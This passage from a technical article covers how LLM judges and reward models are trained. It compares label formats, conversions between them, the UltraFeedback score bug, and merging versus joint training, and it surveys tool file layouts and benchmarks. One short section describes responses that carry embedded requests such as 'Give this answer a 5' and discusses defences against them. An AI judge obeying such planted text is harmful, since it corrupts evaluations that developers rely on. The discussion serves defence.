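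This method also gives a reason to put the reasoning before the verdict. If the judge wrote its verdict first, the reward would be fixed before the critique began, so the critique could not improve it.

The drawback is that bad reasoning can earn a reward by luck. A judge that guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and one that picks randomly from five scores is right a fifth of the time. Con-J learned from contrasting judgements but also depended on preference labels to sort them. As its verdicts became more accurate, its rationales also became more accurate but less consistent with those verdicts. In one case, it picked the right one of two answers to an arithmetic problem, but its rationale called the wrong answer "accurate" and discussed presentation instead of the calculation error.

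Later methods keep the short record and change what happens during training. *J1* adds a reward for giving the same verdict when the order of the responses is swapped, and REAL, the 2026 method described earlier, gives partial credit for scores close to the right one. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the judge write and run code before it decides, so it can, for example, count the words in a response when the user asked for exactly 200. The resulting 8-billion-parameter judge beat 32-billion-parameter reasoning judges on one benchmark of human preferences.

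### When the template gets in the way

A judge's prompt contains text written for someone else, which can interfere with the judge's task. The user in Atla's example ends by asking for help with the author's note, and a judge might write the note instead of scoring the response. A response might also contain a sentence such as "Give this answer a 5", which the judge should evaluate rather than follow.

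Clear markers around the quoted text should help, and so should training records where that text contains such a request and the correct verdict is unaffected by it. Checking the output format will catch a judge that writes an author's note, but not one that gives the requested 5, because 5 is a valid score.

Training can also cause the opposite problem, making a judge ignore its real instructions. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four fine-tuned judges on one another's tasks. Prometheus, trained to score single responses, correlated at 0.864 with the reference scores on its own test set, compared with 0.742 for GPT-4. When asked to choose between two responses on another judge's test set, it was right only 24.6% of the time. Having it score each response separately and comparing the scores raised this to 54.2%, so part of the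 failure came from the unfamiliar task format.

Changing the instructions had little effect on the judges. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept their usual output format when Huang and colleagues told them to explain their reasoning first. Auto-J and Prometheus performed about the same whether or not the prompt named the quality to judge, such as factual accuracy. Adding a few worked examples, which often helps general-purpose models, cut JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test set from 82.4% to 68.6%.

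Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judges into narrow classifiers. They tested this by training one model that wrote its verdict and two ordinary classifiers, one of them about 20 times smaller, on the same data. All three were 81–82% accurate on JudgeLM's test set, so being able to write text had added almost nothing to accuracy. Their verdicts also agreed with one another much more than with GPT-4's.

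One reason is that a judge can learn to ignore an instruction that is the same in every training record, which is why Llama Guard's developers varied the policy. But variety within one template may not be enough. Prometheus was trained on about a thousand rubrics and still performed poorly outside its usual task.

These judges date from 2023, and most had learned only one kind of task. Selene Mini, which learned three, kept its advantage over the original Llama model when Atla rewrote the RewardBench prompts in formats such as Markdown and JSON. It also agreed with experts more often than Llama did on medical conversations (74% against 64%) and financial questions (72% against 66%). This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't have to produce a narrow classifier, although changing a prompt's layout is an easier test than changing the task.

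A developer who already has a narrow judge can restrict it to cases it handles well. Huang and colleagues sent GPT-4 the half of the cases on which JudgeLM was least confident. Average accuracy across four test sets rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% GPT-4 achieved when it judged every case.

### Long agent transcripts

Agents produce longer records than chatbots, with many actions, results and pieces of reasoning. A judge may have to find the step that caused a failure. Developers can create training data for this by inserting an error into a run, so they know exactly where the fault is. But the insertion can leave traces that reveal which step was changed.

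*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports such a trace in 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. Each run had 30 steps. In all but one run, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step because of how the benchmark's developers had restarted the agent. Judges fine-tuned on these runs found the error 99.7–100% of the time, while GPT-4.1, without that training, found it 58.8% of the time.

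Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, leaving the error unchanged. Accuracy fell by 98–99 points for the fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter judges, by 31–36 points for the 8-billion-parameter judges, and by only about 4 points for GPT-4.1. The training labels had all been correct, but the judges had learned to find where the reasoning stopped instead of how to recognise a mistake.

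A simple check can reveal this kind of problem before training. Xu and Gao gave a word-counting classifier one step at a time, so it couldn't compare steps, and it still found the error in every run. If part of a record is enough to predict the label, a high score doesn't show that a judge has used the rest. Natural errors are harder to find with such shortcuts. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but 20.0% of those agents had made on their own, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones.

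A record can also leave out the evidence behind its label. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied 6,858 pairs of websites and games that AI agents had built. People had used both versions before voting for one, so a vote might depend on a frozen screen or a character that moved the wrong way. An evaluator that reads only the code has to guess whether such problems occurred.

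Chi and colleagues therefore had another agent use each application for 30 actions and added its screenshots, actions and reasoning to the evaluator's input. They tested this with a Bradley-Terry reward model and with prompted judges, limiting the code to 32,000 tokens. The reward model's accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.2%, and the accuracy of one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rose from 65.6% to 69.1%. Another judge, GPT 5.6 Luna, did not improve significantly. Chi and colleagues suspect this is because it makes poor use of visual information.

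## Converting labels and training on several formats

Developers often have labels in one format and need another. Converting them with a script is much cheaper than a new round of annotation, but it can't add information that annotators didn't record. Developers with labels in several formats must also decide whether to train one judge on all of them, and published experiments have produced conflicting results about the best way to do it.

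### What each conversion loses

In the boiling-point example, A gives 93 °C with an explanation, C gives only 93 °C, and B gives 100 °C.

| Labels available | Converted to | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: A 5, C 4, B 1 | Comparisons | A over C, C over B, A over B | The gaps of 1, 3 and 4 points |
| Scores: A 5, C 4, B 1 | Pass or fail, with a pass mark of 4 | A and C pass, B fails | The difference between A and C |
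| Temperature correct: A yes, C yes, B no | Comparisons | A over B, C over B | Any order between A and C |
| A over C, C over B, A over B | Scores | A highest, B lowest | The zero point and the size of the gaps |

When a developer converts scores into comparisons, a one-point gap and a four-point gap produce the same kind of label. The developer can keep the gap in an extra field and use it as a margin or weight in the Bradley-Terry loss. Equal scores produce no comparison. Nvidia's Wang and colleagues consider converted scores insufficient for a fair test of comparisons.

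A pass mark of 4 happens to give the right answers about temperature here. But a rude response with the right temperature might score 3, and the script would mark it as a fail. The converted label only records whether the response scored at least 4, so a judge trained on it with the instruction "Is the temperature correct?" will learn some wrong answers.

Yes-or-no labels can be converted into comparisons by pairing every response that passed with every one that failed. With four responses, this gives four of the six possible comparisons if two pass, and none if all four pass.

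Converting comparisons to scores requires a model such as Bradley-Terry and more than one vote per pair. With only one vote per pair, the fit keeps improving as the gaps between scores widen. If 75% of annotators prefer A to C and 95% prefer C to B, the gaps are the log-odds, ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1 between A and C and ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 between C and B. The votes determine only these gaps, so scores of 0 for B, 2.9 for C and 4.0 for A fit as well as 10, 12.9 and 14.0.

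To put these numbers on a scale from 1 to 5, the developer needs known scores for at least two of the responses. If B is a 1 and A is a 5, rescaling the numbers to fit gives C about 3.9. That is close to the annotator's 4, but a close match isn't guaranteed, because the gaps between the numbers measure how many people agreed on which response was better, not how much better it was.

The conversion can still be very useful when only the order matters. Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*, wanted to rank 322 million web documents by qualities such as factual accuracy and engagement. That many documents can be paired in about 52 quadrillion ways, so they drew pairs from a sample of 200,000 and had GPT-4.1-mini compare each pair in both orders. They kept the probability that the judge gave to each document rather than only the winner, which preserves some information about close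 calls. They then trained a small model with a Bradley-Terry loss to score single documents. The best version agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 91.7% of held-out comparisons, averaged over six criteria. The documents don't answer different prompts, and the judge compared them across the whole sample, so one ranking covers them all, but no particular score means that a document is accurate.

### When a 1 became a 10

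The 2023 dataset UltraFeedback shows what can go wrong when developers turn scores into pairs. It has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. GPT-4 rated every response on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and separately wrote a critique with an overall score. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025), the widely used "binarized" version labels the response with the highest overall score "chosen" and a random one of the other three "rejected".

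In November 2023 the data-labelling company Argilla sorted the chosen responses by score and found that many of the best-scored ones were bad. Their critiques were scathing, but their score was usually 10, the highest possible. According to a bug report by dvsrepo (2023), *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, scores of 1 or less had turned into high ones such as 10, 8.0 or 7.5. A script that treated small scores as fractions of 1 and multiplied them by ten could have produced these values, but the bug report doesn't identify the cause.

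An error like this does far more damage after conversion. In the raw scores, it affects one of a prompt's four responses. But the conversion picks the response with the highest score, so one that wrongly receives a 10 will almost always be chosen. If B's score of 1 for "100 °C" had turned into a 10, the pair would have taught a model to prefer the wrong temperature.

Argilla's team looked for affected records by running a sentiment classifier on the critiques. About 1,800 of the top-scored responses, or roughly 3% of all prompts, had a score of 10 and a negative critique. The classifier made mistakes, such as giving a 99% positive rating to a critique containing the complaint that the response had "provided no output", probably because the rest was polite advice. Still, among the 9,964 records at the top of the scale, the correlation between score and sentiment was −0.60, so higher scores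 went with harsher critiques.

While the repair was under way, Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the average of the four ratings. According to dvilasuero's documentation for Notus, a chat model trained on the new pairs, the chosen response changed for about half the prompts. The bug affected only about 3% of prompts, so most of the changes came from replacing the overall score with the average rating. Notus beat Zephyr, which was trained on the overall scores according to *Introducing Notus* on Hugging Face, on a benchmark of general instructions. This result doesn't show that average ratings are better than correct overall scores, and Argilla left that question open.

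### One verdict from four ratings

Averaging ratings can hide important information, even when the ratings are correct. Like Argilla's repair, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) has a judge rate each response from 1 to 5 on the four qualities and chooses the response with the highest average. If one response gets 2 for truthfulness and 5 for the other three qualities, its average is 4.25, which beats a response that gets 4 for everything. The less truthful response becomes "chosen", and the pair doesn't show why.

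The overall score can also conflict with all four ratings. *MAPES* (2026) started with 43,080 binarized pairs in which the chosen response had the better overall score. In 5,417 of them, about one in eight, the chosen response wasn't rated higher than the rejected one on any of the four qualities. *MAPES* dropped these 5,417 pairs. Some of their overall scores may be wrong, and others may reflect a quality that the ratings don't cover.

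*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) tested whether the binarized labels favour some values over others by rescoring 500 random pairs with existing reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but a model's separate safety score agreed on only 45.2%. The paper concludes that the labels contain a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. But 45.2% is only slightly below chance, and many of the pairs probably involved no safety issue, so the result is better evidence that the labels contain little information about safety than that they favour unsafe responses. A developer who needs a safety evaluator can't assume that training on general "chosen" labels will produce one.

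### Two judges, averaged

A developer who has both scores and comparisons could train a single judge on all the records, which is called *joint training*. The developer could also use *model merging*, training a separate judge on each format and then averaging the two judges' weights, the numbers inside the network. Both judges must start from the same base model so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the other.

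Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) compared these approaches in *Prometheus 2*. They started from the Feedback Collection, which has 20,000 instructions with five responses each, one at every score from 1 to 5. Pairing the five responses gives ten comparisons per instruction, or 200,000 in total. There are no ties because the five scores are all different. GPT-4 wrote a new critique for each pair, describing what the two responses had in common and how they differed.

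In its simplest form, merging uses a single proportion, α:

merged weight = α × weight from the scoring judge + (1 − α) × weight from the comparing judge

The final models used a variant that randomly drops some of the changes made in training and enlarges the rest to compensate. The table gives the average correlation with GPT-4's scores on three benchmarks and the average agreement with human preferences on three others.

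| Training | Mistral 7B, scoring | Mistral 7B, comparing | Mixtral 8x7B, scoring | Mixtral 8x7B, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Scores only | 0.539 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Comparisons only | – | 72.6% | – | 75.4% |
| Joint | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Joint training made both models worse at scoring than training on scores alone, while merging made them better. For comparisons, merging has a clear advantage only with the larger model, Mixtral. With Mistral, the merged judge beat the jointly trained one on two benchmarks but lost by more than five points on the third. The merged Mistral's scoring result may be slightly too high, because elsewhere in the paper its correlation on one of the three scoring benchmarks is 0.617 instead of 0.659. Using the lower figure would reduce its average from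 0.624 to 0.610, still well above 0.539.

Averaging several models often helps because their random errors partly cancel out. To test this explanation, Kim and colleagues merged two judges trained on the same format with different random seeds. Merging two scoring judges gave a correlation of 0.517, and merging two comparing judges gave 72.2% accuracy. Both results were slightly worse than a single judge's, so the benefit seems to come from combining formats. When they varied the merging weight α, scoring worked best with equal shares, and comparing worked best with 30% from the scoring judge. They suggest that scoring and comparing are similar enough to share weights but different enough to interfere during joint training, though they acknowledge that they have no theory to support this interpretation.

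### One judge for three tasks

Joint training can still produce a strong judge. FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter model from 2024, was an early attempt at a broad judge and learned by imitating a large collection of human judgements. Salesforce built on this idea with SFR-Judge, trained on 680,000 preference pairs covering single ratings, pairwise comparisons and yes-or-no classification (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*).

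Most of these pairs contrast two judgements of the same material, as in Selene Mini's data. There are three kinds:

- **Critique and verdict (70%).** Llama 3.1 70B judged each example 20 times. Attempts with the correct verdict became the preferred half of a pair, and attempts with a wrong verdict became the rejected half.
- **Verdict only (15%).** These are the same judgements with the critiques removed, which concentrates the training on the decision.
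- **Response deduction (15%).** The judge reads the user's question and a finished judgement, then has to reconstruct the response. For the judgement "The temperature is right, but there is no explanation. Score: 4", the target would be C's "about 93 °C". A weaker model's attempt at the same reconstruction is the rejected half.

Salesforce trained its judges with the same combination of losses that Atla later adopted, and tested them on 13 benchmarks: seven for comparisons, four for ratings and two for classification.

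| Judge | Comparisons, accuracy | Ratings, correlation | Classification, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge 8B | 80.9% | 0.68 | 85.4% |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 81.5% | 0.70 | 84.1% |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 84.3% | 0.76 | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 76.8% | 0.75 | 85.5% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 69.0% | 0.58 | 43.6% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 69.9% | 0.63 | 77.8% |

The comparison figures are somewhat inflated for every judge, because most of those benchmarks were run with the responses in both orders and the table uses the better run. The smaller version of Prometheus 2 was right less than half the time on classification, so a judge trained on scores and comparisons doesn't necessarily learn to answer yes-or-no questions.

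Wang and colleagues also tested the 8B model with some kinds of training removed. Without the verdict-only pairs, its accuracy on comparisons fell from 80.9% to 76.3%. Without response deduction, accuracy fell only to 80.3%, and the correlation for ratings rose from 0.68 to 0.70. Verdict-only pairs therefore helped much more than response deduction, even though the judge still had to write a critique in the test.

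These experiments varied the kinds of training pair but always included all three label formats, so they don't show whether a judge trained only on comparisons from the same data would have been better or worse at comparing. SFR-Judge's advantage over Prometheus 2 doesn't show this either, because the two had different base models, data and training methods.

A general-purpose judge can also be a good starting point for a specialized one. Wang and colleagues trained SFR-Judge 8B further on 12,500 comparisons of answers based on supplied documents. It reached 55.6% on a difficult benchmark of such comparisons, compared with 45.2% for the original Llama model after the same training. SFR-Judge's average on the seven general comparison benchmarks fell only slightly.

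### Changing one response to flip the label

In October 2026, Zangooei and colleagues reported that joint training beat merging, the opposite of the Prometheus 2 result. The difference may come from how they made the pairs.

A small judge learns a yes-or-no question slowly from ordinary binary labels. The responses that pass and the ones that fail usually answer different prompts and differ in many other ways, so it is hard to learn which difference determined the label. Zangooei and colleagues therefore had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite each labelled response to get the opposite label, ideally without changing anything else. In the boiling-point example, C's "about 93 °C" would become "about 100 °C". The new record would contain both responses and the question of which one has the correct temperature.

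A second model, DeepSeek-R1, checked each pair in both orders. If it didn't pick the right response both times, the first model tried again, up to a set limit. About 91% of the labelled responses got an accepted partner, ranging from 85% to 99% depending on the criterion. Both orders of each accepted pair went into the training data.

The changes aren't always small. In the paper's example, a user asks how to pickpocket a stranger. The original response gives a few conditions for doing it, and the rewritten one refuses, explains why and offers other help. The two differ in length, tone and content as well as safety, so a judge could still learn a shortcut, such as looking for the wording of a refusal.

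Zangooei and colleagues trained a separate set of added weights for Qwen3-8B on each of six criteria. Each training record contained a written rationale and then the verdict. In testing, the judge always read one response at a time. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over ten runs of each trained judge.

| Criterion | Untrained | Binary only | Pairs only | Merged | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
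| Reads as AI-written | 64.0 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| Criminal content | 67.5 | 89.4 | 68.3 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| Harmful content | 76.4 | 88.6 | 79.7 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Hallucination | 88.7 | 94.9 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 99.6 |
| Correct tool inputs | 71.6 | 88.8 | 70.4 | 86.6 | 89.9 |
| Correct answer | 78.5 | 94.5 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Average | 74.5 | 87.9 | 75.9 | 86.6 | 90.4 |

Training on pairs alone barely helped, since comparisons don't show where the pass mark is. The merged judge did worse than one trained on binary labels alone on four of the six criteria. Its average score rose from 81.3 to 83.4 to 86.6 as the binary judge's share increased from 25% to 50% to 75%.

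The 2.5-point gain from joint training has several possible causes. Adding the pairs nearly doubled the number of training records and, because the number of passes through the data stayed the same, the amount of training. No experiment added the rewritten responses as ordinary yes-or-no records, so the gain might come from the extra responses rather than from showing them in pairs. Each judge was trained only once, so the ten runs measure variation in its answers but not between training runs.

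The "correct answer" criterion also has a problem with how its data was split. Each question came with one right and one wrong answer, and Zangooei and colleagues divided the answers between training and testing without keeping both answers to a question in the same set. A judge could therefore train on the right answer to a question and be tested on the wrong one. If DeepSeek's rewritten version of the right answer resembled the wrong answer in the test, the pairs would have given joint training an unfair advantage.

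The trained judge also beat much larger models that had no training on these criteria, including Gemini 3.6 Flash at 78.6 and GPT 5.6 at 76.1. This mostly shows the value of learning a particular set of labels. On whether a text reads as AI-written, GPT 5.6 scored only 35.9, far below the untrained Qwen3-8B. Five language models set those labels by vote, and GPT 5.6 may have applied the written criterion more strictly or more leniently than they did.

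### Why merging ignores curvature

Zangooei and colleagues explain their result by the *curvature* of the loss. Training adjusts each weight to make the loss as low as possible, and curvature measures how much the loss rises when a weight moves slightly away from its best value. The exact value matters when curvature is high, but almost any nearby value will do when it is low.

Let θ be the best value of one weight for a given format and h the curvature of that format's loss. If a share w of the training records are binary, joint training settles at:

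joint weight = (w × h(binary) × θ(binary) + (1 − w) × h(pairs) × θ(pairs)) / (w × h(binary) + (1 − w) × h(pairs))

This is an average in which each format counts for more where its loss is more sensitive. Merging leaves out both h terms and mixes every weight in the same proportion, so it gives the same result only if the two curvatures are equal.

Suppose the best value of a weight is 2 for the binary labels and 6 for the pairs, with equal numbers of records. If the binary loss has a curvature of 9 and the pairwise loss a curvature of 1, joint training gives (9 × 2 + 1 × 6) / 10 = 2.4, which is close to the best value for the binary labels. If the curvatures are swapped, it gives 5.6. An equal merge gives 4 in both cases, so it moves the weight far from 2 even when the pairs contain almost no information about the weight.

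The rewritten pairs should suit joint training well. Both responses share a prompt, a criterion and, ideally, a style, so the pairwise loss should be sensitive mainly to the weights that help detect the criterion. A judge that answers the yes-or-no question correctly will also get the pairs right, so training on both tasks shouldn't push the weights in conflicting directions. But the formula simplifies the real losses. Zangooei and colleagues also didn't measure the curvatures of their models, so their experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it directly.

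Zangooei and colleagues also use their theory to explain why merging worked in Prometheus 2. Each judge's weights contain random errors from its limited training data. An equal merge halves the variance of these errors if they are independent between the two judges, but reduces it by only 10% if their correlation is 0.8. They argue that Prometheus 2 used separately collected scores and comparisons, so the errors were largely independent and merging could help a lot. Their own pairs came from the same items as the binary labels, so merging could help only a little.

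That account doesn't fit how Kim and colleagues made their data. The comparisons in Prometheus 2 came from the same 100,000 responses as the scores, with the same instructions and rubrics, and only the critiques were new. The two judges' errors may therefore have been far from independent, yet merging the judges worked.

The conflict more likely comes from what the pairs contrast. A response with a score of 2 and one with a score of 5 can differ in many ways, whereas a rewritten response should differ from the original mainly in the criterion. The tests were also very different. Prometheus 2 is a single judge that both scores and compares responses, using about a thousand rubrics, while Zangooei and colleagues trained six specialists that only answer yes or no. Training merged and joint judges on both kinds of pair, with everything else equal, would show whether the pairs are responsible,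 but nobody has done this yet.

### Learning to score from comparisons

Some developers have only pairwise comparisons but want a judge that can also score one response at a time. Zangooei and colleagues describe J1, a judge trained with reinforcement learning, as one model that learns both tasks together, with the single-response examples taken from the pairs.

PaTaRM, which rewards a judge for scoring the preferred response higher, also has the judge write a rubric for each case instead of using a fixed one. A rubric could help the judge apply the same standard to A and C when it reads them separately.

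The comparisons still don't determine the scale of the scores. A judge that gives A a 5 and C a 4 satisfies the label "A over C", but so does one that gives them a 2 and a 1. The base model's earlier training or a good rubric may keep the scores reasonable, but a developer should check any pass mark against responses with trusted scores.

A judge that both scores and compares responses can also contradict itself, for instance by scoring C higher than A but choosing A when comparing them. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes agreement between scores and comparisons a goal of training. The judge first imitates judgements that follow a written rubric. It then learns through DPO to prefer judgements that don't depend on features such as length, order or formatting. In the last stage, it judges the same responses both separately and together, and reinforcement learning rewards verdicts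 that agree.

The finished 8-billion-parameter judge's separate and joint verdicts matched in 65.5% of cases, compared with 60.6% for the model it started from and 53.8% for the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. They still conflicted about a third of the time, even on a benchmark from the same source as the judge's training data. Removing the last stage lowered agreement with human labels on another test set from 76.8% to 74.5%, which suggests the stage is useful. But Yang and colleagues didn't report how removing it affected the match between separate and joint verdicts, so that improvement of about five points could have come partly from the earlier stages.

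Self-agreement is also a poor goal on its own, because a judge that calls every pair a tie and gives every response the same score agrees with itself perfectly. Some disagreement is reasonable when the scale is coarse enough to give A and C the same score.

### What to check before mixing

Before combining datasets, a developer should read some of the examples with the highest and lowest scores. This takes minutes, and it is how Argilla found the fault in UltraFeedback. It would also reveal a dataset in which 1 is the best score. If the same responses have labels in two formats, a script can count how often the labels conflict. A few conflicts are normal, but many may mean that the annotators were answering different questions. Keeping the original labels next to the converted ones lets the developer fix mistakes later.

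Developers should split the data into training and test sets before converting any labels, and should keep all the records for one prompt in the same set. Each instruction in the Feedback Collection produces five scores and ten comparisons. If a developer split these records at random, most test comparisons would involve responses whose scores the judge had already been trained on.

Conversion also changes how much each format counts in training. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of responses, so comparisons can dominate a mixed dataset even if the developer didn't intend it. The developer can limit the number of pairs per prompt or give pairs less weight in the loss. Discarding records can also balance the data, but it may remove a large share of them. *MAPES* cut the pairs for each of its four qualities to the size of the smallest group, which removed about 39% of the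 training pairs.

The developer should then test the mixed judge on each format separately, because an average can hide a loss. In Prometheus 2, joint training improved Mistral's comparisons slightly but made its scores clearly worse. The developer should also compare the mixed judge with one trained only on the format it will use, with the same number of records and amount of training. If the mixed judge isn't better, the simpler one is the better choice, unless the developer needs a single model for several tasks. In that case, it is worth trying joint training, merging, and training on one format after the other, since Nvidia's reward model improved when comparisons followed scores but not when the order was reversed.

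## Why no format has become the accepted standard

Developers who mix formats have no agreed standard to convert their labels to. In January 2025, Andrei reported that no format was universally accepted. He was writing for Atla, which sold evaluators. In the same post, he announced two new evaluators and called the lack of an accepted recipe an opportunity for the company. Atla therefore had a commercial reason to describe the field as unsettled, but the results he lists support that description. Skywork-Reward, a reward model trained on 80,000 examples, scored 94.3% on RewardBench, while SFR-Judge, trained on a much larger dataset covering all three formats, scored 92.7%.

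### How far the claim holds

Reward models do have something close to a standard format, the preference pair. Malik and colleagues call preference pairs the "canonical formulation" of the training data, and Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, calls the Bradley-Terry model the canonical implementation. Developers disagree mainly about refinements. According to Lambert, many popular projects have modified the Bradley-Terry loss, for instance to use the strength of a preference, but no modification has become a best practice.

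There is less agreement about reward models that learn from yes-or-no labels. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which predict whether an answer is correct, as a niche area whose key papers differ in subtle ways. Some models predict correctness after every token, while another early version generated the word "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. Some papers now use "outcome reward model" for any verifier that predicts correctness. Labels for reasoning steps vary too. Lambert describes process reward models with three labels (correct, neutral and incorrect), but Hugging Face's documented format for TRL stores only true or false, so a developer has to relabel each neutral step as one of the two.

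Andrei's claim still holds for judges almost two years later. Bai and colleagues trained their 2026 judge, described earlier, first on scores and then on pairs, while Zangooei and colleagues trained theirs on yes-or-no labels together with rewritten pairs.

### One comparison in three files

Even developers who agree to use pairwise comparisons store them differently. The table shows how the label "A over C" is written for three tools: TRL and OpenAI's preference fine-tuning service (described in *Direct preference optimization*) and NVIDIA's NeMo RL training library (covered in *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL*). Q is the question, and Q, A and C are each a list of messages.

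| Tool | Record for "A over C" |
|---|---|
| TRL | `{"prompt": Q, "chosen": A, "rejected": C}` |
| OpenAI | `{"input": {"messages": Q}, "preferred_output": A, "non_preferred_output": C}` |
| NeMo RL | `{"context": Q, "completions": [{"rank": 0, "completion": A}, {"rank": 1, "completion": C}]}` |

In NeMo RL, a lower rank is better, so anyone who mistakes the rank for a score will reverse the preference. The format can store a full ranking of A, C and B, but training currently supports only two responses. NeMo RL also accepts TRL's field names for simple questions, through its BinaryPreferenceDataset component. "Binary" here refers to the two responses, not to yes-or-no labels.

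TRL itself has two layouts for pairs. The question can have its own field, as in the table, or appear at the start of both responses. Hugging Face recommends a separate field "whenever possible", but in its list of trainers it recommends the other layout for reward models.

Other companies, including Together AI and Microsoft, have adopted OpenAI's field names, which may outlast the fine-tuning service they came from. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, even active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Amazon has several layouts. AWS's *DPO* describes a tool that accepts either full message lists or separate text fields. According to other AWS documentation, the layout for Amazon's own Nova models puts both responses inside the last assistant message.

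These differences are mostly a nuisance, because a short script can rename the fields and a wrong name usually causes a visible error. In *The training data format of DPO finetuning for gpt-4o-2024-08-06*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asks why the service rejected a training file, and someone replies that the user had written "preferred_completion" instead of "preferred_output".

Missing fields do more harm, because none of the three layouts has a place for ties or for how strongly the annotator preferred one response. A developer who collected this information has to store it elsewhere or lose it. In a Mintlify-hosted guide to TRL's reward trainer, the example for converting arena votes starts by deleting the ties.

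### Where yes-or-no labels and scores fit

TRL can store the verdict that C has the right temperature as `{"prompt": Q, "completion": C, "label": true}`, but its reward trainer accepts only pairs. The trainers that accept this layout, such as the KTO trainer, train a chat model instead of an evaluator. The only yes-or-no labels that TRL has a trainer for evaluators to learn from are labels on reasoning steps.

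TRL has no record type for a numerical score. A developer can train a judge to write "Score: 4" by storing the score as text, but a reward model that learns from numbers needs other software or custom code. Hugging Face's conversion example turns UltraFeedback's ratings into yes-or-no records. NeMo RL's reward-model training supports only Bradley-Terry models, so it has no format for numerical scores or yes-or-no labels.

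OpenAI handles scores and yes-or-no verdicts in a different product, which sets up a prompted judge rather than training one. OpenAI's *Graders* describes a score grader with a range and a pass threshold. For C, a developer could set the range to 1–5 and the threshold to 4. The judge would return a result of 4 and a list of reasoning steps, each with a description and a conclusion. The documentation lists the result before the steps. If the judge fills them in that order, it gives its score before its reasons, which Andrei advises against. OpenAI also counts any output that isn't a number as 0, so on a scale from 0 to 1, a formatting mistake by the judge gives a response the same score as a terrible one.

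OpenAI has a label grader for yes-or-no verdicts. The developer lists the possible labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect", and marks which ones count as a pass. The list can contain more than two labels, so the grader can distinguish A from C and still pass both. These graders are also being phased out, with OpenAI's evaluation platform scheduled to shut down on 30 November 2026.

### Conversations have a shared layout

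The tools' formats for object-level data are much more alike. TRL, OpenAI, NeMo RL and AWS all store a conversation as a list of messages labelled by role. Liquid AI, another model developer, refers its users to Hugging Face's page for the complete reference. The convention is still growing. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models use an extension called Harmony, which adds a "developer" role and separates the model's reasoning from its final answer.

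Judgement data can use the same layout, with the judge's instructions and the quoted responses in the user's message and the verdict in the assistant's. In this limited sense, judgement data already has a standard file. But the rubric, the responses and the scale are all mixed together in one block of text, and a program can't reliably separate them again. Someone who wants to reuse the records for another purpose needs the parts stored separately:

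| Part of the record | Example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric, with a version number | "4 = correct temperature only" | Finding labels made under an old rubric |
| Scale and direction | 1 to 5, higher is better | Telling a good 1 from a bad 1 |
| Annotator | A person's ID, or a model's name and version | Detecting strict annotators and changes of model |
| Response order | C first, A second | Measuring position bias |
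| Critique and its author | "The temperature is right, but there is no explanation" | Removing critiques that a model wrote to defend a known label |

None of the three layouts for pairs has a named field for any of these. A developer can add columns, but another developer's software won't be able to interpret them.

### The same evaluator with different marks

Benchmarks for evaluators are also divided by format, and Andrei sorts them into three groups. RewardBench and its harder successors test pairwise comparison. FLASK and BiGGen Bench test scoring. FLASK uses 12 rubrics, while BiGGen Bench has a separate rubric for each example. LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 fact-checking datasets, tests classification.

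Developers usually report accuracy for comparisons and correlation for scores. For classification, they often report F1, although Salesforce used accuracy for SFR-Judge. The choice can decide which evaluator looks better. Suppose annotators gave A, C and B scores of 5, 4 and 1, and two evaluators scored the same responses:

| Evaluator's scores for A, C and B | Pairs in the right order | Pearson correlation | F1 with a pass mark of 4 |
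|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 | 100% | 0.96 | 0% |
| 4, 5, 1 | 67% | 0.88 | 100% |

The first evaluator puts every pair in the right order but fails every answer. The second ranks the bare answer above the explained one but separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. So an evaluator with 85% accuracy on comparisons can't be ranked against one with a correlation of 0.7 on scores, even if both figures are correct. To compare them, a developer has to run both on the same test, and that test has to match the job the evaluator will do.

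### What RewardBench 2 measures

RewardBench 2 shows how much can vary even within one kind of benchmark. Malik and colleagues built it from 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, maths and safety. Outside the area called Ties, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy instead of the 50% in RewardBench. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on RewardBench. Part of that drop comes from having four options, so scores on the two benchmarks aren't comparable.

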